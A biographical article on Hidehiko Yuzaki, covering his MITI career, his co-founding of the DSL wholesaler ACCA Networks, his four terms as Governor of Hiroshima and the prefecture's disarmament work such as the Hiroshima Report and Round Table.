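# Hidehiko Yuzaki: trade official, broadband founder and Governor of Hiroshima, 2009–2025

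## From the trade ministry to a broadband company, 1990–2009

Hidehiko Yuzaki, born on 4 October 1965, is a Japanese former official and businessman who governed Hiroshima Prefecture for four terms, from November 2009 to November 2025. He spent the 1990s at Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), helped found the broadband company ACCA Networks in 2000 and left it in 2008. Outside Japan, he is known mostly for his work on nuclear disarmament as governor. In June 2026 he became an external director of the telecommunications company SoftBank.

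Japan has 47 prefectures, regional governments that each have a directly elected governor. Hiroshima City is the capital of Hiroshima Prefecture but has its own mayor and administration. The city, not the prefecture, holds the ceremony every 6 August for the victims of the atomic bomb that the United States dropped there in 1945. The mayor reads a Peace Declaration, and the governor gives a separate speech. Survivors of the Hiroshima bombing and the Nagasaki bombing three days later are known as hibakusha.

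Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Under extended deterrence, a nuclear power makes that threat on behalf of its allies. Japan has no nuclear weapons and relies on such a promise from the United States, often called the nuclear umbrella. It also belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states, bars its other members from acquiring the weapons and obliges its parties to pursue disarmament. Japan has not joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), in force since 2021, which bans the weapons outright for its members. The national government controls foreign and defence policy, so a governor of Hiroshima can argue for abolition but cannot change Japan's position himself.

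### Ten years at MITI

Yuzaki grew up in Hiroshima and left for Tokyo on his mother's advice. He told Ekiel (2013), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that she wanted him to see a bigger and more competitive world. He graduated in law from the University of Tokyo in 1990 and that April joined MITI, the ministry that ran Japan's industrial and trade policy. In 1995 he earned an MBA at Stanford. EIKEI University's *YUZAKI Hidehiko*, a faculty profile, dates his time at the ministry from April 1990 to March 2000, so he seems to have studied at Stanford while still an official. The ministry probably sent him, as Japanese ministries often send young staff abroad for a degree.

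SoftBank's *Hidehiko Yuzaki*, the company's biography of its new director, lists his later posts with dates. In June 1995 he became a deputy director in the Nuclear Energy Industry Division of the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, the ministry's energy arm. In May 1997 he moved to the Americas Division of the International Trade Policy Bureau.

His day-to-day work in these jobs is much less clear. *Hidehiko Yuzaki*, an author profile from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, lists automobiles, trade with the United States, energy and start-ups as his fields at the ministry, but does not mention any specific negotiation or policy. Deputy directors are middle-ranking officials who mostly draft and coordinate. His two years working on nuclear power probably do not explain his later views on nuclear weapons.

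The same profile lists the ministry he resigned from as "METI", the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford also places his Americas Division post there. Both use the wrong name, because the government reorganised MITI into METI in January 2001, ten months after Yuzaki left.

In August 1998 the ministry gave Yuzaki his last assignment, a secondment to the Ignite Group, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that invested in information technology. Nineteen months later he resigned and started a company, and Ignite was among its first backers.

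### How ACCA worked

ACCA sold digital subscriber line (DSL) connections. A phone call uses only the lowest frequencies that a copper telephone line can carry. DSL sends data on higher frequencies, so one line can carry a call and an internet connection at the same time. A modem in the home sends the data down the line. At the telephone exchange, where the copper ends, other equipment separates the data from the voice and passes the data on towards an internet provider. The connection was always on, and NTT Communications put its speed at up to tens of times that of dial-up in a background note of 2000.

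A start-up could enter the business because it did not have to lay new cable to the home. But the copper wires and the exchanges belonged to NTT East and NTT West, the regional companies of the former state telephone monopoly, so ACCA had to use their lines and put its own equipment in their buildings. It sold the connections wholesale to internet providers and other carriers, which resold them to households and offices under their own brands.

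ACCA Networks' *意見書* (2000), a written opinion submitted to the government's telecommunications council on 6 November, is about floor space in exchanges. ACCA wanted to know which floor the free space was on, because the cable between floors could make up most of the cost of an installation. It also wanted to be able to reserve space after asking about it. A second *意見書* (2000), dated 4 December, is about the price of the lines. ACCA accepted that DSL was too new, and had too few customers, for the usual cost accounting to work well, but it objected to permanently using the cost model for leased lines.

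In August 2000, NTT Communications and the American DSL wholesaler Covad each paid 1.25 billion yen (about $11.5 million) for 41.8 percent of ACCA, according to the joint release, NTT Communications' *ACCA Networks to deliver broadband local access* (2000). Ignite paid 170 million yen for 6.7 percent, and the founders kept the remaining 9.7 percent.

Covad brought experience and exclusive Japanese rights to its software for automating orders and connections. The trade-press report *Covad Invests Overseas* quotes its chief executive, Robert Knowling, as saying the software licence alone could pay back the whole cash investment. The plan was to equip more than 450 exchanges in 17 urban markets.

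NTT Communications, NTT's long-distance and international arm, brought customers because it owned OCN, one of Japan's largest internet providers, and planned to sell ACCA's lines through it. It was both ACCA's largest Japanese shareholder and a major customer, as well as a sister company of the two firms that owned the copper lines. Those two firms became ACCA's competitors when NTT launched its own DSL service in December 2000.

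Yuzaki was a co-founder of the company. The August 2000 release refers to five founders and calls him "a founder and CEO", although some later profiles list him simply as the founder.

Sources disagree on when he stepped down as chief executive. SoftBank's biography lists him as representative director and vice president from August 2000, while the World Economic Forum's *Yuzaki Hidehiko* gives December. He was still chief executive in the release of 10 August. A colleague, Masahiro Kida, signed the November opinion as representative director, and Yuzaki signed the December one with the same title. A Japanese company can have several representative directors, and Yuzaki kept that rank as vice president, so the signatures do not establish the date, though Kida's fits slightly better with August. Either way, Yuzaki led the company for nine months at most and was its second-in-command for the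 rest of his time there.

### Growth, and a borrowed advantage

ACCA planned to go national in early 2001. That September, SoftBank entered the market with a service called Yahoo! BB. NTT had been charging 4,800 yen a month for 1.5 megabits per second. SoftBank offered 8 megabits for 2,280 yen, about half what other providers charged, according to the network researcher Kenjiro Cho, and included the modem and installation. SoftBank's *Pioneering “Yahoo! BB ADSL” Broadband Service Brought to a Close* (2024) describes the red shopping bags, each containing a modem, that became a common sight in Japanese cities. In lecture slides at Stanford in December 2002, Parker (2002) used SoftBank's DSL business as a case study in disruptive pricing. The slides name five operators, including ACCA.

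SoftBank made the price cut that reshaped the market, but Yuzaki remembers ACCA competing aggressively on price too. "We stormed the market with low prices," he told Ekiel, which may be true of the first months.

ACCA still grew quickly. By December 2004 it had about 1.2 million subscribers on its ordinary service and some 34,000 firms on a service with a guaranteed minimum speed, FinanceAsia reported, which made it the fifth-largest seller of DSL in Japan. It listed on JASDAQ, then an exchange for younger companies, in March 2005 and hoped to raise 7 billion yen. (The Bulletin's profile has it listing on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, which is a slip.)

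In the Stanford interview Yuzaki said revenue had reached $400 million in four years. The figure is plausible, though perhaps rounded up. At the exchange rate of early 2005 it comes to about 42 billion yen. The rival wholesaler eAccess had revenue of 57.9 billion yen in the year to March 2005, according to its earnings report, *平成17年3月期 決算短信（非連結）* (2005), so 42 billion is the right order of magnitude for a somewhat smaller firm. Spread over 1.2 million subscribers, it is roughly 2,900 yen per line per month. That looks high for a wholesaler in a market where SoftBank had launched at 2,280 yen retail, though business customers would have paid more.

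It is less clear when ACCA first made a profit. FinanceAsia wrote that capital spending had kept the company unprofitable since its founding. Shinsei Bank's *Equity and Management Structural Reforms of ACCA Networks* (2007), a release issued jointly with ACCA and Ignite, calls it the first DSL provider to post profits. Both accounts can be right only if ACCA's first profit came shortly before its listing. By then eAccess had already reported an operating profit of 4.1 billion yen for the year to March 2004, so the claim that ACCA was first is doubtful.

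Yuzaki's main business lesson from these years was that an advantage that belongs to someone else can quickly become a disadvantage. He told Ekiel that ACCA had built its strength on an alliance with an incumbent, NTT, which set it apart from rivals and let it grow fast. When the DSL market became saturated, ACCA needed to move into other services, but NTT did not promote them, and ACCA did not have enough time to find new partners.

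Other sources support much of this. By 2007 ACCA and NTT Communications were jointly serving about 600,000 OCN users, equal to half of all the subscribers ACCA had reported at the end of 2004. A company that gets so many of its customers through one partner has little room to act alone. An ACCA manager also confirmed the saturation, telling Weekly BCN (*WiMAXが新たな柱に*, 2007) that the end of DSL's growth had been in sight and that a listed company had no choice but to grow. Yuzaki is the only source for the claim that NTT Communications held back on new services. In their 2007 release, the companies spoke warmly of NTT Communications, as is usual in joint releases, but also promised that ACCA would now operate from "a more independent standpoint".

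### The wireless bid and the fight with eAccess

The new business was to be WiMAX, a technology for fast wireless internet access. ACCA began studying it in 2004 and 2005 with two people, one who knew fixed networks and one who knew radio. In April 2006 it set up a project office directly under the president, Yoshio Sakata, and in June it started a field trial in Yokosuka. Weekly BCN reported that the team had wanted a more urban site but gave up because other operators were already testing in urban areas and the rents were too high.

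In June 2007 NTT Communications, whose stake had already fallen to 19.7 percent, sold another 5 percent to a fund that Ignite, the firm that had hosted Yuzaki in 1998, had set up with Shinsei Bank. On the day of the sale, Masaharu Kimura, formerly of IBM Japan, replaced Sakata as chief executive.

The wireless plan was very large for a company of ACCA's size. The International Business Times reported that ACCA would put about 30 billion yen into a 72 billion yen venture and hold just over 40 percent, while the mobile operator NTT DoCoMo would take 26 percent. ACCA's contribution was more than four times what it had hoped to raise by listing. The venture, ACCA Wireless (2007), applied for its radio licence on 11 October, but in December the communications ministry chose Willcom and a group led by the operator KDDI instead.

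eAccess moved within weeks. Horiuchi (堀内, 2008), in *１月、２月に見る株主総会Ｑ＆Ａ*, a briefing on shareholder disputes, sets out the sequence. On 16 January 2008 eAccess, by then a shareholder, put forward its own proposal on the election of directors for ACCA's annual meeting in March. It began collecting proxy votes and on 23 January asked for the list of shareholders. ACCA refused five days later on the ground that eAccess was a competitor, which company law allowed as a reason, and on 29 January it came out against the proposal itself. On 21 February eAccess withdrew the proposal and stopped collecting proxies.

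Yuzaki left ACCA in March 2008, the month of that meeting. His profiles give no reason for his departure, and Horiuchi's briefing does not mention him. The failed licence bid and the contest over the board could explain why he left, but only the timing suggests a connection.

By February 2009 ACCA was a subsidiary of eAccess, and the two companies signed a merger agreement that month. ACCA's shareholders approved it in March, and the merger took effect on 25 June 2009, according to eAccess's annual securities report (*有価証券報告書*, 2009). eAccess merged with Willcom in 2014 to form Ymobile, which SoftBank's mobile company absorbed in April 2015. What was left of ACCA therefore became part of the company that had undercut it in 2001 and whose board Yuzaki joined in 2026.

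He told Ekiel that his biggest failure was a loss of humility. During the early price war, a struggling competitor proposed a partnership, but ACCA was sure it could manage alone and turned the offer down. The competitor was "pushed to the edge", merged with another company and eventually outgrew ACCA. Yuzaki did not name the competitor. eAccess and SoftBank's DSL business both became larger than ACCA, but his account is too brief to show whether he meant either of them. The story complicates his other lesson, since ACCA suffered from relying too heavily on one partner and, by his own account, also from refusing another.

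Yuzaki still named the company first when Ekiel asked about his greatest achievement. He said it had introduced broadband and had a very big impact on the internet in Japan. Its more than one million lines were a real contribution, though four other sellers had more subscribers.

After ACCA he became executive partner of Office Y. SoftBank's biography credits him with consulting and advisory work in corporate planning, finance, organisation and venture management, and some of that presumably dates from this period of about twenty months. The voters of Hiroshima Prefecture elected him governor in November 2009. He told Ekiel in April 2013 that the business leader he most admired was Louis Gerstner, who had turned IBM around by bringing a sense of urgency to it. He thought the prefecture needed the same from him.

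## Four terms as governor and the posts that followed, 2009–2026

### The 2009 election

No incumbent stood in Hiroshima Prefecture's election for governor on 8 November 2009, because Yūzan Fujita, aged 60 and governor since 1993, was leaving after four terms. According to The Japan Times' *Yuzaki wins Hiroshima gubernatorial election* (2009), the main issue was whether voters would choose a successor who would continue Fujita's administrative and financial reforms.

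The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which had governed Japan for most of the post-war period, could not agree on a successor to Fujita. His supporters among the party's prefectural assembly members backed Yuzaki, as did members of the Democratic Party of Japan, which had just taken power nationally. Fujita's LDP critics endorsed Anri Kawai, a 36-year-old former assembly member. Shizuka Kamei, a national minister who led the small People's New Party, also supported her.

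Yuzaki campaigned on his experience in government and business. The Japan Times thought he had also won over local companies by promising regional economic policies, such as promoting tourism around the Seto Inland Sea.

Yuzaki ran as an independent in that election, though some online biographies call him the LDP's candidate. Hiroshima City's official record, which gives the party of each of the five candidates, lists him as an independent. GetHiroshima's *Governor Yuzaki secures second four-year term*, a report from a local English-language site, also says he ran as an independent in 2009. The mistake is easy to make because part of the LDP supported him, but another part supported Kawai, who was also formally an independent. Yuzaki stayed on good terms with the party. In September 2021 he spoke up for Fumio Kishida, a member of parliament from Hiroshima, who became LDP leader and prime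 minister that autumn.

Yuzaki won 395,638 votes, or 52.3 percent, about twice Kawai's 195,623. Shoji Murakami of the Japanese Communist Party came third with 10.2 percent, and two independents shared the rest. Yuzaki took 56.5 percent in Hiroshima City and just under half in the rest of the prefecture. His best ward in the city was Saeki, where he was born, and his worst was Asaminami, where Kawai lived.

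### Three easy re-elections

Yuzaki never faced a close contest again. In 2013 he still stood as an independent, but the LDP, its ally New Komeito and the Democratic Party of Japan all backed him. His only opponent was Osamu Onishi, a senior Communist in the prefecture. The Japan Times' *Hiroshima Gov. Yuzaki cruises toward re-election* (2013) reports that Yuzaki campaigned on jobs and economic development and Onishi on welfare. In 2017 his only opponent was Atsumi Takami, an independent. In 2021 he faced the Communist Takae Nakamura and the independent Masatoshi Tarutani.

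| Election | Yuzaki's votes | Share of valid votes | Turnout | Share of all eligible voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2009 | 395,638 | 52.3% | 33.71% | 17% |
| 10 November 2013 | 646,316 | 88.8% | 31.97% | 28% |
| 12 November 2017 | 647,315 | 90.1% | 31.09% | about 28% |
| 14 November 2021 | 707,371 | 89.5% | 34.67% | 31% |

The 2013 vote figures come from the Japan Research Institute for Local Government's list of governors' elections, which rounds Yuzaki's share up to 88.9 percent. The 2013 turnout comes from GetHiroshima. The 2017 vote figures come from the City of Hiroshima's record of that election, and that year's prefecture-wide turnout comes from the city's election commission.

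The landslides look smaller as a share of all eligible voters, as the last column of the table shows. In 2021 the prefecture had 2,304,302 eligible voters. About 31 percent of them voted for Yuzaki, fewer than 4 percent voted for someone else, and nearly all the others stayed at home. We cannot tell from the result what most of those who didn't vote for him thought of him. Some were probably content and saw no need to vote, while others may have disliked him but had no candidate they wanted instead.

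Low turnout was an old problem in the prefecture. In records that start in 1947, turnout peaked at 81 percent in 1951 and was lowest in 2005, at 27.14 percent, when Fujita won his last term. Turnout was higher than that at all four of Yuzaki's elections, and in 2021 it was the highest since 1993. Blaming him for the problem would therefore be unfair, though turnout remained low in his elections.

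Shares near 90 percent were also less unusual than they look. In the institute's list of each prefecture's latest result as of April 2016, 43 of the 47 governors had faced an opponent. Nineteen of them had won more than 80 percent of the vote, and in 17 of those races the runner-up was a Communist or had Communist backing. Hiroshima's result was the fourth highest. Such results tend to occur in Japan when the larger parties jointly back a sitting governor or do not oppose him, and only the Communists mount a challenge.

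Those who did vote showed little sign of active protest. Of the 263,019 ballots cast in Hiroshima City in 2017, only 1,553 were blank, about 0.6 percent. Takami, the only other candidate that year, fell 514 votes short of the tenth of valid votes needed to get the election deposit back. By 2021 Yuzaki's support was also spread evenly, ranging from 87.0 percent in Naka, the central ward of Hiroshima City, to 93.7 percent in the small mountain town of Akiōta.

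These results are good evidence that almost nobody in the prefecture's politics wanted to remove him, but much weaker evidence that voters supported any particular policy of his, because he never faced a rival with a serious chance of winning after 2009.

### Business ideas in a prefectural office

When Ekiel asked him in 2013 for the big idea behind his work in ten words or fewer, Yuzaki answered, "Increase the value of the region." He wanted to build social and economic systems that would keep producing innovation and new businesses, which he expected to make the prefecture wealthier and more secure. He was also proud of changing how the prefectural government worked, but he gave no example and said he wanted to have more impact.

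His advice on success in that interview stressed persistence over original ideas. Plenty of people have good ideas, he said, but few keep carrying them out, adjusting to the results and trying again. This is a manager's view of government, and it depends on measuring results honestly. He named the use of business skills for social causes as the greatest innovation of the previous decade and gave Muhammad Yunus's Grameen Bank, a Bangladeshi lender to the poor, as his example.

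He made a more unusual proposal in a class for students at Oxford. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that he suggested using more competition in government to counter the moral hazard of election cycles. Moral hazard arises when people make decisions whose bad consequences will fall on someone else. A governor who faces election every four years may prefer spending that brings benefits before the next vote and leave a successor to pay for it. The school's account is too short to show whether he wanted prefectures to compete with each other or departments and contractors to compete within one.

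If he meant prefectures, the idea has some merit. Residents and companies can compare prefectures and move, which puts some pressure on a governor who faces no serious challenger in elections. But when a family moves to Hiroshima from a neighbouring prefecture, Hiroshima gains what the other prefecture loses, so Japan as a whole may gain nothing. Competition also does little for long-term projects if people judge a prefecture by its current taxes and services.

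Prefectures can compete on policy only as far as the national government lets them set their own policies. By March 2025 Yuzaki chaired the National Governors' Association's special committee on decentralisation. The prefecture's notice of the committee's 28 March meeting lists two topics: the division of roles between the national and local governments, and the part local governments should play in national decisions.

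### Families and young people

By 2013 GetHiroshima was calling him the man behind two well-known projects, a flying doctor service called "Doctor Heli" and a tourism campaign called "Oshii! Hiroshima". The site translated the campaign's name as "Hiroshima, nice but no cigar!" The Japanese word *oshii* describes a near miss and is one syllable short of *oishii*, "delicious".

His later domestic policy focused more on families. In October 2020 the prefecture adopted a long-term plan, the Hiroshima Vision, built around the words security, pride and challenge. The prefecture reasoned that people who worry less about daily life will be readier to try something new. One of the plan's main measures was Hiroshima Neuvola, named after Finland's maternity and child health clinics. In this programme, local agencies work together to stay in touch with families from pregnancy onwards, listen to their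 worries and offer support.

According to the prefecture's report on fiscal 2024, which ended in March 2025, this service had reached 18 of the prefecture's 23 municipalities. A related trial in four municipalities combined data on children from health, welfare and education services to spot signs of risk early and offer help before a family reached a crisis. By the end of that fiscal year, the prefecture had written up the trial's achievements and problems.

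According to the same report, births kept falling despite years of measures to support marriage, childbirth and child-rearing. This does not show that Neuvola failed, because births were falling across Japan and parents may value the help even if it doesn't lead them to have another child. A fairer test would compare families in municipalities that adopted the service early with similar families elsewhere.

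Yuzaki also argued that the problem lay partly in the home. In his policy speech of 17 February 2025, he told the prefectural assembly that husbands spent about a quarter as much time as their wives on housework and childcare. He said this held back women's careers and pointed to continuing gender gaps in pay, promotion to management and seats on elected councils. His administration was therefore trying to change both men's and women's attitudes.

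Criticism was sharper over people leaving the prefecture. Three days after that speech, Yoshii, an assembly member speaking for an LDP group, raised the latest migration figures and said the situation was still severe. In 2024, about 2,300 more people moved out of Hiroshima than moved in, which put it 38th among the 47 prefectures.

Even the 2,300 figure needs care, because the national government had just begun to count people who moved to and from other countries. Hiroshima had asked for a statistic that better reflected its real position. The request was reasonable, since a worker who arrives from abroad is as much a new resident as one from Osaka. But foreign arrivals can offset the loss of young people to other prefectures, so the figure does not measure how many residents Hiroshima was losing to them.

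In fiscal 2024 the prefecture investigated why young people were leaving, and for fiscal 2025 Yuzaki proposed 23 projects worth 9.85 billion yen to slow the decline. One of them subsidised companies that helped new employees repay their student loans. The prefecture raised the subsidy rate for small and medium-sized firms and removed the upper limit, as Yoshii's group had proposed. Yoshii warmly praised the change, but it was a small part of the package, at about 100 million yen over three years.

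Those projects began in his last year, too late for him to show results. During his time in office, the number of eligible voters fell from 2,307,449 in 2009 to 2,239,410 in 2025, even though Japan lowered the voting age from 20 to 18 in between. Deaths account for part of the decline, and no governor could have reversed Japan's ageing. Still, he could not point to growth in the number of adults choosing to live in Hiroshima, which would have been one of the clearest signs that the region's value had increased.

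### The new hospital

The largest project he left unfinished was a new central hospital. In his speech to the assembly on 1 April 2025, he argued for it by saying that doctors were unevenly distributed between areas and specialties and that the number of young doctors was falling. He also said that medical staff and equipment were spread across too many places, and linked this to the growing number of cases in which ambulance crews struggled to get a patient into hospital.

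The new hospital was meant to treat the most urgent and complex cases and to train young doctors, some of whom would then support clinics and hospitals in the mountains. The argument is plausible, because a larger hospital sees more patients with rare conditions and can offer better training. But rural patients live far from the city, so they benefit only if the doctors go out to them or if an ambulance or helicopter can bring them in quickly enough.

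To run it, the prefecture set up a separate public corporation, the Hiroshima Prefectural Hospital Organisation, on the day of the speech. The assembly had approved its articles in February 2024, its medium-term goals that December and the related ordinances in February 2025, and the national government gave its permission in March. The corporation took over three existing hospitals, and Yuzaki asked the assembly to approve the corporation's five-year plan.

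This arrangement gives the hospitals their own management while the prefecture keeps control of their goals. It also fits his wish to change how the administration worked. But the discussions had already lasted more than ten years, and in the same speech he told the assembly that construction costs had risen sharply. Whether the hospital is worth its price will depend on his successor's decisions.

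### Succession and new posts

Yuzaki did not stand for a fifth term, although Japan sets no limit on how many terms a governor may serve and two governors on the institute's 2016 list were in their sixth. Like Fujita, he left at 60 after 16 years in office. Jiji Press' *1st Female Governor Elected in Hiroshima Pref* (2025) reports that he was stepping down after four terms but gives no reason.

Mika Yokota, aged 54, won the election of 9 November 2025 and became the prefecture's first female governor. GetHiroshima's *Hiroshima Prefecture elects its first female governor* describes her as a former agriculture ministry official who had been deputy governor of Toyama Prefecture. She had been one of Yuzaki's deputies only since April. During the campaign she promised to continue and develop his policies, and she emphasized making communities attractive to young people and women.

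The LDP, Komeito and two opposition parties, the Constitutional Democrats and the Democratic Party for the People, all endorsed Yokota. The political establishment Yuzaki left behind was thus much more united than in 2009, when it had quarrelled over Fujita's successor. Yokota beat two opponents, one of them with Communist backing, by nearly half a million votes.

The result gave Yokota a clear mandate for continuity, but fewer people voted. The prefecture counted 673,914 voters, or 30.09 percent, the second-lowest turnout since 1947. Turnout had risen when the governorship changed hands in 1993 and 2009, but this time it fell by more than four points. Given the turnout and her margin, Yokota cannot have received more than about 590,000 votes, fewer than Yuzaki won at any of his re-elections.

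Yuzaki's term ended on 28 November 2025. SoftBank lists him as a visiting professor at Hiroshima University and the Prefectural University of Hiroshima from April 2026, and as a project professor at Keio University in Tokyo from June. Japanese universities generally use the title "project professor" for fixed-term appointments.

He also joined SoftBank's board in June, returning to telecommunications 18 years after he left ACCA. The company designates him an independent officer, a stock-exchange category for board members unlikely to have a conflict of interest with ordinary shareholders. He held no SoftBank shares as of 23 June 2026 and had no post at any other listed company.

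## The prefecture's disarmament work, 2011–2025

A prefecture has no seat in arms talks and cannot sign a treaty or offer another country anything in return for disarming. Yuzaki faced these limits on a lobbying trip to the United States in November 2011. Hiroshima City wanted to host an NPT review conference, which the treaty's members hold every five years. Yuzaki asked Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, to help if Japan made a formal request. According to the prefecture's release on the trip, Ban answered that the conference had never met outside the UN, that running it elsewhere would be difficult and that this was a matter for the Japanese government.

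A governor can invite experts to Hiroshima, publish research, train young people and lobby officials. The city's name helps, since few regional politicians meet the UN Secretary-General and a White House official in the same week, as Yuzaki did. But this work reduces the nuclear danger only if it leads a government to act differently, which is much harder to show than the number of meetings and reports.

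### The 2011 plan

Yuzaki went to America to promote the *“Hiroshima for Global Peace” Plan*, which Hiroshima Prefecture had published in October. Yasushi Akashi, a former UN under-secretary-general, chaired the committee that wrote it. The members included two former foreign ministers, Yoriko Kawaguchi of Japan and Gareth Evans of Australia, and the American political scientists Scott Sagan and John Ikenberry. They settled the text on 17 October in a closed seven-hour meeting, according to Kano (2011) in *“A Hiroshima for Global Peace” plan seeks to promote nuclear arms reduction*.

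The United States and Russia held more than 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons, so nearly all reductions had come from deals between the two. The committee expected those deals to eventually stop, because neither country would want to lose its lead as their arsenals shrank towards the size of the others. The smaller nuclear powers kept their weapons mainly because of nearby rivals. The committee therefore wanted talks among many more states and work on the regional disputes, especially in Asia, that made governments want nuclear weapons. It also wanted Hiroshima to use its experience of reconstruction to help countries recovering from war.

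The forecast has been fairly accurate. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Russia had argued that any new talks should include France and Britain, and China refused to join until the two largest nuclear powers made further cuts. But the committee also thought that relations between Washington and Moscow had become stable enough to do without threats of mutual destruction. That judgment looks wrong after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

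Some of the committee's proposals were beyond the prefecture's power, such as negotiations in Hiroshima between the nuclear and non-nuclear powers of the Asia-Pacific. The committee also proposed a regular round table, a "score card" of what states had done, training courses and a permanent support body. These needed only money, staff and willing experts, and most of the prefecture's later disarmament work came from them.

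On the American trip, Yuzaki visited six cities in eight days and held 11 meetings, plus talks with four foundations. He told reporters that Ban would support the plan and called this "a big push for us", as quoted in The Japan Times' *Hiroshima peace plan gets U.N. boost* (2011). According to the prefecture's release, Ban offered political support and expert knowledge, and said he looked forward to seeing a concrete roadmap.

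In Washington, Yuzaki met Laura Holgate, who handled terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction at the US National Security Council. She told him that the plan matched the American government's agenda. President Obama had already committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons in 2009, so her encouraging response isn't evidence that the plan influenced American policy. Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, praised the plan's practical steps against nuclear terrorism, according to *Hiroshima governor requests cooperation from U.S. officials for global peace plan* (Kano, 2011). The foundations were friendly, but MacArthur's vice-president said it might work with Hiroshima once there was a concrete project such as the round table, and the head of the Skoll Foundation wanted to see a long-term roadmap. The prefecture reported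 no grant from any of the foundations.

Yuzaki went back in 2014 and 2015. In 2014, Angela Kane, the UN's head of disarmament, praised the prefecture's new projects, and Yuzaki publicly urged Obama to come to Hiroshima, according to a release by Hiroshima Prefecture (2014). In 2015 he held 17 meetings around that year's NPT review conference, which ended without an agreed final document. Obama came to Hiroshima in May 2016, the first sitting American president to do so. Many others had also asked for the visit, and there is no evidence that Yuzaki's requests were decisive.

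### Scoring states: the Hiroshima Report

The "score card" became the Hiroshima Report, an annual survey that first appeared in 2012. The NPT's members had agreed on a 64-point action plan in 2010, and the prefecture wanted someone to check whether they carried it out. Researchers at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, a Tokyo think tank, compile the report. They describe the year's events and then score each country under fixed criteria in three areas: disarmament, non-proliferation (stopping the spread of weapons to more states) and nuclear security (protecting materials and facilities from theft or attack). The survey covers the nuclear-armed states and major non-nuclear ones.

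The latest edition, the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026), shows why such a survey is useful. The world total of nuclear warheads had fallen to an estimated 12,241, but that total includes retired warheads. Military stockpiles, which exclude them, had grown, and China alone had added about 100 warheads in a year.

The researchers also report that Japan was working with the United States to strengthen extended deterrence, and that it decided not to attend the 2025 meeting of TPNW members even as an observer. Reporting this counts in their favour, since a Japanese public body pays for the project.

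Their influence is harder to see. A low score might embarrass a government that cares about its reputation, and diplomats from non-nuclear states could cite the scores in negotiations. A low score is unlikely to sway North Korea, which calls its nuclear programme irreversible. In the preface to the 2026 edition, the editors name no government that changed a policy because of its score, and they write that conditions have become "increasingly severe" since the project began. They give results for two review conferences after 2010, those of 2015 and 2022, and neither agreed on a final document. No index could have prevented the war in Ukraine or China's build-up, so these trends aren't a fair measure of the researchers' work, but they make it hard to claim success.

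### The Round Table

The Hiroshima Round Table began in 2013. At each two-day meeting, experts discuss disarmament in private and then publish their conclusions. It has met every year except 2020, according to Hiroshima Prefecture's *Hiroshima Roundtable*. The prefecture counts the 2025 meeting as the twelfth, which fits one missed year, although a commentary in The Japan Times (2024) refers to two.

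Diplomats call talks between private experts "Track 2" and talks between governments "Track 1". The 2011 committee hoped that the Round Table would start as Track 2 and gradually move towards Track 1. By Yuzaki's last meeting, in September 2025, it had made little progress towards that. The prefecture's list of participants has 17 names, including his own: seven from Japan, five from the United States and one each from Australia, China, South Korea, Poland and Russia. Nobody on it was a serving official of a nuclear-armed state, though Andrew Weber had been a US assistant secretary of defence. The Chinese participant, Tong Zhao, worked for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The list has no one from India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

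Many of the participants had been involved from the start. Evans, Sagan, Ikenberry and Nobuyasu Abe, all members of the 2011 committee, came in 2025. Abe also comments on drafts of the Hiroshima Report. Kiichi Fujiwara, who had led the plan's task force, chaired the meeting. Nobumasa Akiyama, who had served on the task force, chairs the Report's research committee and took over the Round Table in 2026. This gives the work continuity and experienced people, but it also means that the same small circle wrote the plan, runs much of the work that came out of it and comments on the results.

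At first the Round Table's main product was a statement by the chair. In the *Chair's Statement* (2023), for example, the chair warned that President Putin's remark about a "precedent" for using nuclear weapons risked making their use seem normal. Since 2024 the experts have produced a longer annual document, Hiroshima Watch. Unlike the Report, which gives scores, it gives the experts' opinions on what governments have promised and recommends what they should do next.

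Shintani (2025) reported in *Hiroshima Round Table concludes* that the organisers planned to send the 2025 edition to all 193 UN member states, but the foreign ministries that receive it may not read it. The private discussions are a better argument for the Round Table. In 2025 some participants worried about a growing belief that Ukraine had invited invasion by giving up the nuclear weapons on its soil. Russian and Chinese participants and a former Pentagon official can discuss such a question more freely in Hiroshima than their governments could, and they may take ideas home. Any such influence would leave little public trace, so the lack of evidence for it is a weaker sign of failure for the Round Table than for the Report.

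The Round Table continued after Yuzaki left. In September 2026, under Governor Yokota, the experts drew on a new survey of nuclear risks over the next 12 months and focused on steps that governments could take immediately. Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the UN and president of the 2026 NPT review conference, took part, which brought the meeting closer to official diplomacy than it had been a year earlier.

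### HOPe and the training of young people

The 2011 committee worried about what would happen when a governor lost interest or the prefecture ran short of money. It proposed a support body with some autonomy and did not want the people of Hiroshima to bear the whole cost. The prefecture eventually created the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace (HOPe), which brings together 20 organisations, including the prefecture, Hiroshima University, the business association Hiroshima Keizai Doyukai and Mayors for Peace, an international network of cities. HOPe commissions the Hiroshima Report and co-hosts the Round Table.

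HOPe isn't very autonomous. Yuzaki was its president while he was governor, and Yokota now holds both posts. HOPe's address in the Report is that of a team inside the prefectural government. A governor who wanted to shrink the programme could probably do so. HOPe came through its first change of governor, but Yokota had promised to continue Yuzaki's policies.

The cost of this work is unclear. Neither the prefecture's account of the Round Table nor the preface to the Report includes a budget. Residents would need separate figures for each project to judge whether the money is well spent.

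HOPe and the prefecture also run the Hiroshima-ICAN Academy on Nuclear Weapons and Global Security. ICAN, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work towards the TPNW. The academy takes university and graduate students and young professionals from nuclear and non-nuclear states. They study online and in Hiroshima, where they learn what the bomb did and hear from specialists in security, diplomacy and campaigning. Programmes for younger students include a course for the prefecture's high school pupils and an international forum every August.

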